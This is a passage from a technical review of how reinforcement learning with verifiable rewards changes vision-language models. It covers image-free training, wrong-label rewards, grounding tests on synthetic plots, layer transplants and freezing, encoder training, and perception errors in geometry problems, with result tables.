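Blind training did slightly better than normal training at both levels. The gap between text and image widened from 3.5 points to more than 7 with both kinds of training, but level 4 accuracy remained about 60% of level 1 accuracy. That is roughly what one would expect if the models had only become better at physics, so the wider gap does not mean they became worse at reading images.

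Even if individual problems can't be solved without their images, a model may still learn from the whole set, because the problems share formulas, phrasing and typical answers. Xiang and colleagues tested this by deleting text as well as images from the training questions. With a quarter of the text removed, the best gain on MathVerse was about 26.6 points, and with all of it removed the gain was almost zero. Training without images therefore depends on the text. Some of what the model learns may be shortcuts, such as favouring common answers, but its gain on text-only physics problems suggests that it also gets better at solving problems.

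Images did help in some cases. On two physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, training Qwen3-VL-4B with images clearly beat training it without them. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B had largely learned the answer format, it gained 9.6 points on MathVerse with images and 3.9 without.

Text-only training can bring similar improvements. *Magistral* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning on text alone, a model's score rose by 5 points on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and by 12 points on the vision version of the harder MMMU-Pro. The largest improvements were on science questions that require textual reasoning. *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that shuffling or removing the images during supervised fine-tuning barely changed scores on visual mathematics, although removing them lowered scores on general questions about photographs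 much more.

### Training on wrong labels

Researchers can also test what a model learns from a reward by making the reward wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, describes a well-known result on text. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why.

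Visual tasks seem to depend more on correct rewards. In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate items on computer and phone screens, and separately to name pet breeds in photographs. They replaced some or all of the correct labels with wrong ones.

| Labels used in training | Locating screen items | Naming pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.6% | 59.2% |
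| All wrong | 71.0% | 54.7% |
| Half wrong | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| All correct | 82.2% | 70.7% |

With only wrong labels, the screen score rose by the equivalent of two questions out of 500, and the pet score fell. This is a harsher test than random rewards because correct answers are never rewarded. Xu and colleagues also tried random rewards on the screen task and found that ordinary GRPO did better than random rewards even when only a small proportion of its labels were correct.

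However, some of the improvement on screens did not require correct labels. When the researchers added a term that first encouraged varied outputs and later confident ones, training on only wrong labels raised the score to 75.8%. This increase was 45% of the gain from ordinary training on correct labels, and it presumably comes from an ability the model already had. On pets, the same method lowered the score to 54.3%.

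### Reading a value and finding a point

Benchmark accuracy combines several visual skills, so Ye and colleagues built simpler tests to separate them. In one example, a plot shows eight labelled points, the lowest of which is K8 at (−1, −1). In each of the three tasks, the model has to give this point's x-coordinate, but it gets a different amount of help.

| Task | Help given | What the model has to do |
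|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked value | The question names K8, and an arrow marks it | Read the coordinate |
| Finding a named point | The question names K8 | Locate K8 and read the coordinate |
| Finding a point from a relation, or "discovery" | The question asks about the point with the smallest y-coordinate | Work out which point is meant, locate it and read the coordinate |

A second version of the plot moves K8 to (6, −1). K8 is still the lowest point and the question is the same, but the answer changes from −1 to 6. In tests that score such plots in pairs, the model must answer correctly for both. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer would give the same answer twice and score zero.

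Geometry training improved some of these skills much more than others. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 32.0% of the pairs that tested reading a marked value. Training on Geometry3K raised this by 14.3 points with real images and by 13.8 points with grey canvases. On pairs that tested finding a named point, the model started at 45.5%, then gained 1.8 points with real images, too little to distinguish from no change, and lost 2.8 points with grey canvases. The model therefore got better at reading a value whose position was marked, even when trained without real images, but showed no clear improvement at finding a named point.

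The 7-billion-parameter model did learn a little from the images. Training with real images raised its score on finding named points by 3.5 percentage points from 76.8%, while the 1.2-percentage-point rise after training with grey canvases could be due to chance. On plots with 20 points, its accuracy at finding a point from a relation went from 47.0% to 46.0% after either kind of training.

### Better scores and worse grounding

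Grounding, the ability to locate what a question refers to, can get worse while benchmark scores stay high. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on real Geometry3K images for 400 steps instead of 100, in two separate runs. They also trained the vision encoder, which they had kept frozen in the shorter runs.

| Steps | Geometry3K accuracy, run 1 | Geometry3K accuracy, run 2 | Finding a named point, run 1 | Finding a named point, run 2 |
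|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

Nearly all of the lasting benchmark gain came in the first 100 steps, when grounding was still intact. Over the next 300 steps, the benchmark score rose by at most 2.5 points, while grounding fell by five to seven. In the first run, 137 of the 601 problems switched between correct and incorrect after step 100, though the net gain was only three correct answers. The longer runs also used a different selection of problems and a reward for formatting, so the experiment does not show whether the length, the trainable encoder or something else caused the loss of grounding.

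The errors were consistent across models. In the shorter experiment, each of the three models trained on grey canvases failed 45 to 51 pairs that the base model had solved, and 39 of these pairs were the same for all three. All three models were wrong on 40 individual images, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. The most common mistake was to answer 1 where the correct answer was −1. For 29 of those 39 images, at least one model trained on real images made the same mistake, so the training images cannot be the cause. More likely, training strengthened misreadings to which the base model was already prone, much as Yang found that text models settled on their base models' common mistakes.

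### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues argue that models learn to use images when they cannot earn the reward any other way. They call a task visually resolvable if a correct answer requires evidence from the image and the model succeeds often enough to learn. To test this, they generated plots with 8 or 12 labelled points and paired each plot with a version that had one change. The change moved the target in a third of the pairs, made a different point the target in another third, and did not affect the answer in the rest.

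The 2,880 training questions asked for either a coordinate or the name of a point described by a relation. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in only 133 of 46,080 attempts without the images. The researchers then trained it with ordinary GRPO, giving half of the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. They tested it on new plots with 20 points, more than the training plots had.

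| Task on 20-point plots | Before training | Grey canvases, 30 steps | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a marked value | 61.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| Finding a named point | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Finding a point from a relation | 42.5% | 38.5% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| Naming the point that fits a relation | 82.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

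Training on real images more than doubled the model's accuracy at finding a point from a relation, while training on grey canvases produced essentially none of this gain. Across four independent pairs of runs, the model trained on real images led by 33.5 to 38.0 percentage points after 30 steps. It also improved at reading marked values and finding named points, although it wasn't trained on either task. When the researchers replaced the test images with grey canvases, its accuracy at finding and naming points from relations fell to zero.

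The grey-canvas model received almost no reward for correct answers, which weakens the comparison. At the first training step, only 2% to 5% of its answer groups on coordinate questions contained both a correct and an incorrect answer, and none did on naming questions. It may have learned nothing because training had almost nothing to reinforce. The comparison still rules out formatting practice and exposure to the questions as causes of the improvement.

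Ye and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment that kept both the image and the reward. They added a detailed caption to each training question, written by a much larger model that had not seen the question. For plots like those in training, the caption alone was enough to answer 58% of the relation questions with 8 points and about 45% of those with 12. The model trained with captions received almost as much reward for correct answers as the one trained on images alone, with 97% to 99% correct by step 30. But when both were tested with only the image, the model trained with captions had gained 12.0 percentage points at finding points from relations, compared with 32.3 for the other. It had apparently learned to take answers from the caption when it could. Even with captions at test time, it scored no more than 65.5%.

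High training reward also did not mean that learning had finished. With images alone, the average reward passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on plots with 12 and 20 points, which were more crowded than those in training, kept rising until step 75.

### How far the new skill carries

The model also improved on plots that the researchers had built before they designed the training set. The share of pairs on which it found a named point correctly rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. After 30 training steps, the gain was 16.2 points when the model trained on real images and 0.2 points when it trained on grey canvases, so the improvement on these plots came from the training images.

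Transfer to other formats was much weaker. Accuracy on a separate test of reading marked plots rose by at most 5.3 points, and scores on tables were already close to 100%. Ye and colleagues also tried a different synthetic training set with three types of question. Training on it improved the model's reading of marked values by 15 to 23 points but not its ability to find named points. To teach a particular visual skill, the training questions therefore have to require that skill, not just the image.

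Training only on synthetic plots had a drawback. The researchers mixed the plots with ordinary visual problems from ViRL39K while keeping the total amount of training constant. The results below come from single runs of 30 steps, and the discovery test used a separate set of 20-point plots.

| Synthetic share of training | Gain in finding a point from a relation | Other ViRL39K problems | MathVista | BLINK |
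|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not applicable | 50.9% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% | not reported | not reported |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% | 69.6% | 54.7% |
| Two thirds | +27.0 points | 52.2% | not reported | not reported |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% | 53.2% | 45.7% |

When synthetic plots made up one third of the training mixture, the model achieved more than 80% of the full gain on plots without losing accuracy on ordinary problems. Training only on ordinary problems improved accuracy on those problems the most but did not improve accuracy on plots. Training only on plots reduced accuracy on ViRL39K's multiple-choice questions from 64.0% to 32.5%.

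### A more reliable skill or new coverage

These experiments show that a model can learn from images through an ordinary reward, but they don't show that it learned to solve problems the base model couldn't. Before training, Ye and colleagues had the base model attempt each synthetic training question 16 times. On 92.9% of the questions, it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and did better with the image than without it. The base model therefore failed all 16 attempts on at most 7.1% of the questions. Most of the improvement seems to have come from taking a visual skill the base model could already use some of the time and making it reliable enough to use on new plots.

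Lucky guesses may exaggerate that coverage. The plots use 14 possible coordinate values, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 16 attempts 69% of the time. If the answer were the name of one of eight points, the chance would be 88%. But the base model clearly had some of the skill already, because its single-attempt accuracy on 20-point plots was 42.5%, far above the 7% expected from guessing a coordinate.

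The base model failed to name the right point on 35 of the 200 questions in the main test. On these 35, accuracy at finding the point's coordinate rose from 14.3% (5 questions) to 62.9% (22 questions) after 30 training steps with real images, but stayed at 14.3% with grey canvases. This is the clearest sign that training did more than help the model read the coordinates of points it could already pick out. However, the base model had only one attempt to name each point, using its most likely answer, and might have named some of them correctly with more attempts.

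Improvement on the separate parts of the task can explain most of the gain, without a new way of combining them. Before training, the model named the right point 82.5% of the time and found the coordinate of a named point 62.0% of the time. If errors in the two parts were independent, it would get both right 51% of the time, compared with the 42.5% it achieved. After 30 training steps, it named the right point 88% of the time and found the coordinate 74.0% of the time. The score expected under independence rose by about as much as the actual score.

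Results from training on the separate skills support this explanation. Ye and colleagues trained three models to name points from relations and to find the coordinates of named points, but never to do both in one question. These models scored between 69.5% and 72.0% on the combined task, about four points below models trained on it directly. They could combine the two skills after practising them separately, although the base model could already do so some of the time.

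The synthetic experiments kept the vision encoder and projector frozen, so the language model received the same image tokens before and after training. The information needed to find the points was therefore already in those tokens, and the language model learned to use it more reliably. This looks more like better use of existing information than new perception, but it still changed what the model could do dependably.

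The experiment provides less evidence about written reasoning, because the tests of finding and naming points limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves little room for a chain of thought. It also used only synthetic plots and Qwen2.5-VL models. The 3-billion-parameter version improved too, from 24.5% to 54.5% on 20-point plots after 30 steps, but Ye and colleagues did not compare the base and trained models over hundreds of attempts.

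Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, did compare base and trained models over many attempts, on a different visual task. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models to rate the quality of photographs, then had the base and trained models rate every test image 512 times. They measured how well each full set of ratings matched people's ranking of the images. The trained models did better at every number of attempts, and even the best of the base model's 512 sets was worse than a typical set from the trained model.

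This differs from pass@k because it selects the best complete set of ratings, not the best rating for each image. Random errors on individual images largely cancel out in the overall score, so extra attempts help much less than on a problem with one correct answer. Li and colleagues instead averaged the base model's ratings of each image. On unfamiliar collections of photographs, these averages often did as well as a single set of ratings from the trained model, but they remained well behind on collections like the one used in training. Training therefore made ratings less noisy everywhere but improved the underlying judgement mainly on familiar kinds of images.

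The training reward did not ensure that models judged the photographs. When the researchers added text that correlated with the human ratings, models learned to predict the ratings from the text, even when the text had nothing to do with image quality. The same text did not have this effect when it was uncorrelated with the ratings.

Ratings also sometimes improved without depending on better written reasoning. Li and colleagues replaced each model's chain of thought with one it had written about another image, but kept the original image. This reduced the 7-billion-parameter base model's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.05. For a version trained to put images in the right order, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, so its ratings depended almost entirely on the image. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to match the human scores relied much more on its chain of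 thought, and its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39.

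## Which parts of the model the training changes

Researchers can also look for the effects of training in the model's weights. If reinforcement learning only reweights solutions that the base model already reaches, it should barely change how the model encodes images, because the choice among solutions happens in the language model. Ye and colleagues' coordinate-plot experiments fit this expectation, since the model improved while its vision encoder was frozen.

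Knowing which weights changed is not enough to determine whether training created new visual reasoning. A language model could learn a new way of reasoning from the same image tokens, and a better encoder might only make an existing solution more reliable. The location of the changes is more useful for predicting which errors a given kind of training can correct.

### Locating vision and reasoning in the layers

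In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) took trained models apart and reassembled them, which they call "Frankenstein-style" analysis. They studied three public model families, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. In each, developers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-VL model on written reasoning and then applied GRPO, so the fine-tuned checkpoint is the base model for judging what reinforcement learning did.

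To find where the original Qwen model processes visual information, the researchers made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the word shown or the number of objects. While the model processed one image, they replaced that image's tokens at a chosen layer with those from the other. If the answer changed, they inferred that the layer was using that information. To find where reasoning happens, they skipped one layer at a time and counted how many more text-based math problems the model got wrong.

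Recognising objects depended mainly on the language model's early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects also needed the middle ones. Mathematics depended most on the late layers. Li and colleagues therefore split the 28 layers into an early group of ten and middle and late groups of nine each. Even the early group comes after the vision encoder, which the study does not test separately.

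The researchers then measured how far training had moved the weights in each layer. Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, reinforcement learning also concentrated its changes in fewer independent directions than fine-tuning did. Even a change in a single direction can affect every answer. It adds a matrix σuvᵀ to a layer's weights, where u and v are vectors and σ is the size of the change, and this shifts the layer's output for any input vector h by σ(v·h)u. Such a shift could make an old solution more frequent or help produce a new one, so the concentration alone doesn't show that training only reweighted existing solutions.

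After reinforcement learning, the reasoning tokens also attended more to the image tokens in the later layers of all three model families. The trained models may therefore draw on the image more while they reason, although more attention does not guarantee that they read it correctly.

### Three scores from small tests

Li and colleagues used three scores to separate seeing from reasoning. The vision score is the share of general image questions that a model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly with a black image in its place. The alignment score, short for vision-to-reasoning alignment, measures how often a model answers visual mathematics questions correctly both with the image and with a written description of it. The reasoning score is accuracy on text problems from MATH-500.

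| Family | Score | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| OpenMMReasoner | Alignment | 46 | 55 | 61 |
| OpenMMReasoner | Reasoning | 63 | 78 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| MMR1 | Alignment | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| MMR1 | Reasoning | 63 | 60 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Vision | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Alignment | 46 | 56 | 59 |
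| ReVisual-R1 | Reasoning | 63 | 81 | 88 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the vision score in two families and raised it in the third, while alignment rose in all three. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reliably improves the link between vision and reasoning but not vision itself.

These differences are small for the size of the tests. The researchers do not state how many questions they used, but every score is a whole percentage. A test on all 500 problems in MATH-500 would usually give a fraction, so each score probably comes from about 100 questions. OpenMMReasoner's six-point rise in alignment would then mean six more correct answers overall. If training changed the result on 20 questions, with 13 gains and seven losses, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 26% of the time. The fact that all three families changed in the same direction adds only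 a little evidence, because three random changes would do so one time in four.

The scores also mix the abilities they are meant to separate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 13 of those correctly without it. Its vision score is the difference, 47. If training raises the 13 to 18, the score falls to 42, even though the model still answers 60 correctly with the image. Blind training shows that reinforcement learning can improve answers given without images, so a lower vision score does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse at using images.

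A model's alignment score can rise only because the model gets better at mathematics, since it will then solve more problems from both the image and the description. OpenMMReasoner's alignment score rose while its reasoning score stayed at 78, which is evidence against better mathematics as the explanation, but the tests are too small to rule it out.

### Transplanting groups of layers

Li and colleagues copied groups of layers from each reinforcement-trained model into its fine-tuned predecessor to see which layers were responsible for the improvement. When they copied the middle and late layers together, alignment scores rose by 4, 5 and 3 points in the three model families, and reasoning scores by 3, 1 and 4. No other combination of copied layers improved both scores in every family. They take this as evidence that the useful changes are in the middle and late layers.

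The fine-tuned model, the reinforcement-trained model and the six hybrids cover every combination of fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of the three groups. For each group, we can therefore compare the average score of the four models with the reinforcement-trained version to the average score of the four with the fine-tuned version. Li and colleagues do not make this calculation, but the results below follow from their scores.

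| Reinforcement-trained group | Alignment: OpenMMReasoner | Alignment: MMR1 | Alignment: ReVisual-R1 | Reasoning: OpenMMReasoner | Reasoning: MMR1 | Reasoning: ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +1.50 | +4.50 | −2.25 | −2.50 | +9.00 | +2.25 |
| Middle | +4.00 | −0.50 | +3.75 | +5.00 | −8.00 | +1.25 |
| Late | 0.00 | +2.00 | −0.75 | −1.00 | 0.00 | +2.25 |

Averaged over the model families, the late layers add only 0.4 points to each score. The middle layers add 2.4 points to the alignment score, but they lower MMR1's reasoning score by 8 points. No group of layers raises both scores in every family, and with so few questions, most of these effects could be noise.

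Copying only MMR1's early layers raised its reasoning score from 60 to 79, compared with 62 for the complete reinforcement-trained model. Yet in the layer-skipping test, mathematics depended little on the early layers. Hybrid models may be unreliable evidence here because they join layers that did not train together, so their scores may reflect both what each layer learned and how well the layers fit together.

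### Freezing layers during training

Li and colleagues also repeated OpenMMReasoner's reinforcement learning with one group of layers frozen at a time. If the late layers are necessary for the improvement, freezing them should prevent it. The last column gives average accuracy on three visual mathematics benchmarks (MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse).

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | Benchmark average |
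|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 34 | 21 | 26 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 33.3 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 34.6 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 32.6 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 33.2 |

With the late layers frozen, the model kept six of the eight points gained in alignment and all eight gained in reasoning. These results do not support the paper's claim that freezing those layers eliminates the improvements. Freezing the middle layers gave the best reasoning score. Benchmark accuracy is little help here because ordinary reinforcement learning did not raise the average. The table does support the weaker claim that the model can improve without changes to its early layers.

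The same fine-tuned model scored 55 on alignment and 78 on reasoning in the transplant test but only 21 and 26 in the freezing experiment, and the paper does not explain the drop. The frozen runs used very small batches and capped responses at 2,048 tokens, while the unfrozen model appears to be the published one, trained with the original recipe. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of freezing with that of a smaller training run.

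### Whether reinforcement learning improves the vision encoder

In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) examined the vision encoder, which Li and colleagues left out. They report that reinforcement learning produces better encoders than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This seems at first to contradict the idea that training mainly changes how the language model uses images.

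Most of their experiments do not use verifiable rewards, however. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, it minimises

−log s(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

where s is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, π and π₀ are the current and starting models' probabilities, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

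Song and colleagues connected Qwen2.5 language models to vision encoders of several sizes and trained them on 3.2 million examples. They then trained each model on 20,000 more examples with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. With a 3-billion-parameter language model and one of the encoders, DPO scored 4.2 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on questions about text and charts and 2.4 points higher on other vision-centred questions, but only 0.3 points higher on questions that depend more on knowledge.

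Song and colleagues also detached the encoders and trained a simple classifier on their features to recognise photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Encoders trained with DPO scored up to about two points higher than those trained with fine-tuning. But DPO also trains on the rejected answers, which fine-tuning never uses, so the advantage may come partly from the extra information. They acknowledge this limitation.

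One of their experiments does use GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, using software designed for drawing boxes around objects. The segmentation test below measures how well a small network can label each patch of an image from the encoder's features.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 image-question benchmarks | 62.8 | 65.9 |
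| Text and chart questions | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet classification from encoder features | 52.01 | 53.94 |
| Segmentation from encoder features | 33.71 | 35.54 |

The comparison doesn't include the encoder's score before either kind of training. If fine-tuning had lowered ImageNet accuracy from 54% to 52% and GRPO had barely changed the encoder, the table would look the same. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder was better after GRPO than after this fine-tuning run, but not that GRPO improved it.

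Song and colleagues compare some trained encoders with the originals. They froze each encoder, connected it to a new language model, and trained that model the same way each time. The average benchmark score was 52.4 with the original 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 encoder, 54.6 when the encoder had gone through supervised training only, and 55.6 when it had gone through supervised training followed by DPO. Encoders can therefore improve through training with a language model. But supervised training alone produced 2.2 points of the 3.2-point gain, and neither result involves a verifiable reward.

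### Training one component at a time

A stronger test is to train only one part of the model and see whether it can learn the task. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, using images that people can check by eye but can hardly describe in words. In one task, objects in a scene form a hidden word. Another shows distorted three-dimensional characters like those in a captcha, and a third hides characters among coloured dots, as in a colour blindness test. Each task has 150 images.

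Fifteen models scored close to zero on these tasks, even with 32 attempts per image. Gao and colleagues then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@32. "Projector" refers to what the paper calls the adapter.

| Parts trained | Hidden words | Distorted characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.3% |
| Vision encoder | 86.7% / 94.7% | 94.0% / 98.0% | 87.3% / 98.7% |
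| Vision encoder and projector | 82.0% / 94.7% | 95.3% / 97.3% | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| Projector | 0% / 5.3% | 0% / 0% | 1.3% / 6.7% |
| Language model | 0% / 2.7% | 0% / 0% | 0.7% / 14.0% |
| Whole model | 90.0% / 94.7% | 95.3% / 98.0% | 77.3% / 79.3% |

All the trained models in this table were trained with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The results therefore show where the obstacle is for these images, but not whether reinforcement learning could remove it.

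GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward would have had almost nothing to learn from. Before training, the model failed all 4,800 attempts at the hidden words, so its average success rate on them was below 0.07% at 95% confidence. At that rate, at most about one in 200 groups of eight answers would contain a correct one.

The table also bears on the paper's theory. Gao and colleagues divide the loss of visual information into two parts:

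‖z\* − z̃‖ ≤ ‖z\* − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − z̃‖

Here z\* is an ideal representation of what the task requires, f(x) is the encoder's output for image x, and z̃ is the best reconstruction of that output from the projected tokens. The first term on the right is the encoder's error and the second is the loss in the projector. The paper emphasises the projector, which it describes as discarding details that are hard to put into words.

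The experiment points to the encoder instead. Training the encoder with the projector unchanged brought high scores, so the original projector can pass on the necessary details. Training only the projector achieved almost nothing, which suggests that the untrained encoder did not supply those details in a usable form. The gains did not carry over to tasks with other visual styles, so the encoder seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of picture rather than to see better in general.

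Gao and colleagues used GRPO in a separate experiment on OCR-VQA, a set of questions about text in images. Training only the vision encoder worked about as well as training the whole model, so a reward for correct answers can usefully change an encoder. But OCR-VQA is a much easier visual test. With supervised fine-tuning, all the configurations learned it about equally well, including those that left the encoder unchanged. The encoder evidently captured the necessary information from the start, so the GRPO experiment does not show that a reward can make an encoder capture details it had been missing.

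### Missing information and unused information

These results conflict less once we separate information the encoder never passes on from information it passes on but the language model does not use. The language model receives the image only as tokens, so if two images produce the same tokens, it gives the same answer probabilities for both. Changing its weights cannot then make it answer correctly for both images if the right answers differ. When the tokens do differ in the relevant way, training the language model alone may be enough.

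Ye and colleagues' plots and the blood cells are both cases of unused information. Jeddi and colleagues' simple classifier identified nearly all of the blood cells from the base model's image features, while the model itself did barely better than chance. The hidden words and distorted characters seem to be cases of missing information, because neither the language model nor the projector could learn to read them without changes to the encoder.

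In practice, the difference is partly one of degree. Two different images rarely produce exactly the same tokens, and a faint or tangled signal may be present but too hard for the language model to learn from. Unlike Jeddi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues did not train a classifier on the original encoder's features, so their images may belong to this intermediate case.

*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) shows how much GRPO's results depend on the form of the input. The researchers used GRPO to train two Qwen3-VL models on spatial reasoning problems presented as text, as plain images or as images with added text symbols.

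| Input | 4 billion parameters, before and after | 8 billion parameters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.8% → 10.8% | 10.0% → 12.8% |
| Plain image | 1.4% → 0.8% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Image with text symbols | 1.4% → 5.2% | 1.2% → 5.8% |

The smaller model started at 1.4% on both kinds of image. GRPO improved it on the images with symbols but made no measurable progress on the plain ones, so a higher initial success rate cannot explain the improvement. The symbols may have supplied information missing from the image tokens, or put existing information into a form the language model could use.

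Even when a model can extract the information, a reward for the final answer may do little to improve how it reads the image. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of Sudoku grids and of graphs to be coloured so that no two connected points match. The models first transcribed the picture into text and then solved the puzzle. The researchers measured perception by checking the transcription, and reasoning by having the model solve the puzzle from a correct transcription. They trained two models of about 2 billion parameters on each puzzle, and reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception in all four cases.

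Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward. A correct transcription gets no reward if the solution fails, so the reward is a noisy signal of whether the model read the picture correctly. Across sampled answers, reward correlated with correct perception at 0.34 to 0.43 and with correct reasoning at 0.65 to 1.00. The reasoning figure is partly a result of how the test scores reasoning, at least for Sudoku. The test counts a solution as correct if it fits the model's own transcription, but a misread grid often has no solution, so some perception errors also count as reasoning errors.

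Changing the reward gives more direct support. After ordinary reinforcement learning, one of the models transcribed 22.6% of the 500 graph-colouring test pictures correctly and solved 18.8%. When half of the reward depended on the transcription, it transcribed 25.4% correctly and solved 22.4%, a gain of 14 correct transcriptions and 18 correct solutions. Ordinary training had therefore left room to improve the model's perception, although most transcriptions were still wrong under either reward.

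## Where wrong steps in a visual reasoning chain come from

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, describe a geometry problem that takes three steps to solve. The figure shows a circle with centre G and a chord DF. A line of length 10 runs from G to the chord and meets it at a right angle at E. The radius is 26, and the task is to find DE. The model first has to read from the diagram that GE is 10 and perpendicular to the chord. It then has to relate the lengths by stating that DEG is a right-angled triangle whose longest side, DG, is a radius and so has length 26. Finally, it computes DE = √(26² − 10²) = 24.

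This chain can fail at four points.

| Failure | Example | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not encoded | The image tokens do not carry the label 10, so the model guesses 12 | 23.1 |
| Evidence misread | The tokens carry the label, but the model reads it as 16 | 20.5 |
| Evidence lost | The model reads 10 correctly but uses 20 several paragraphs later | 16.6 |
| Bad inference | The model has the right lengths but treats 26 as one of the shorter sides | 27.9 |

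The first three are perception errors, because the model misreports the figure. A reader can recognise lost evidence when the model contradicts its own earlier line. But missing evidence and misread evidence look the same in the written reasoning, so they can only be distinguished by testing the encoder and its tokens.

A wrong step does not always produce a wrong answer. On one geometry problem, Qwen2.5-VL-7B based its reasoning on a right triangle OAE that is not in the figure. After RLVR, the model used a segment RG that is not in the figure either. Both versions still gave the correct answer, 24, which earns the full reward.

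### What each account of training predicts

If training only reweights existing solutions, the trained model's wrong steps should also occur in the base model's samples. Some errors may become much rarer, but the trained model should still misread a figure that the base model misreads in every one of 256 samples. If training adds a new visual operation, some errors that the base model makes in every sample should disappear.

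To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to sample both models many times on each problem, as with accuracy, and also label every chain. The error studies discussed here label only one response per problem, and they do not record which wrong step came first. One misreading of the image can cause several bad inferences, so an annotator who counts every wrong step could blame reasoning for a failure that began with that misreading.

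### Misread figures before and after training

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with rewards for correct answers and formatting. Three annotators read the trained models' responses to geometry questions from MathVista and to the versions of MathVerse problems that depend most on the figure. They recorded a perception error when a response misdescribed something essential to the solution. For Qwen2-VL, they found such errors in 72% of 50 wrong responses on MathVista and 68% of 25 on MathVerse. For Qwen2.5-VL, the shares were 78% and 76%.

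These percentages describe only the errors that remain after training, so they don't show whether training improved perception. Xiao and colleagues tested this by comparing each model with its base model on the same 50 MathVista problems.

| Model | Read correctly, answered correctly | Read correctly, answered wrongly | Misread, answered correctly | Misread, answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
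| Qwen2-VL, before | 15 | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| Qwen2-VL, after | 23 | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, before | 19 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after | 23 | 1 | 15 | 11 |

Correct answers rose from 19 to 28 for Qwen2-VL and from 30 to 38 for Qwen2.5-VL. Correct readings rose much less, from 19 to 23 and from 22 to 24. Qwen2-VL's reading improved on five problems and got worse on one, while Qwen2.5-VL's improved on four and got worse on two. McNemar's test, which uses only the problems that changed, gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.69, so neither gain in reading was statistically significant.

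A test this small can detect only large effects. With six changed problems, even a five-to-one split is not significant. Suppose that training corrected the model's reading on 10% of problems and spoiled it on 2%. In a sample of 50, that would mean five corrected readings and one spoiled on average, which are the counts observed for Qwen2-VL. A test on 50 problems would detect this improvement only about one time in five, and detecting it four times in five would take roughly 160 problems. The result therefore does not show that RLVR left perception unchanged.

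The table gives better evidence about what happens after a correct reading. Before training, Qwen2-VL solved 15 of the 19 problems whose figures it read correctly. After training, it read 23 correctly and solved them all. Qwen2.5-VL went from 19 of 22 to 23 of 24. Training removed most of the reasoning errors, so misreadings made up a larger share of the remaining failures even though there were fewer of them. A model can therefore have a high share of perception errors after training even if its perception has improved.

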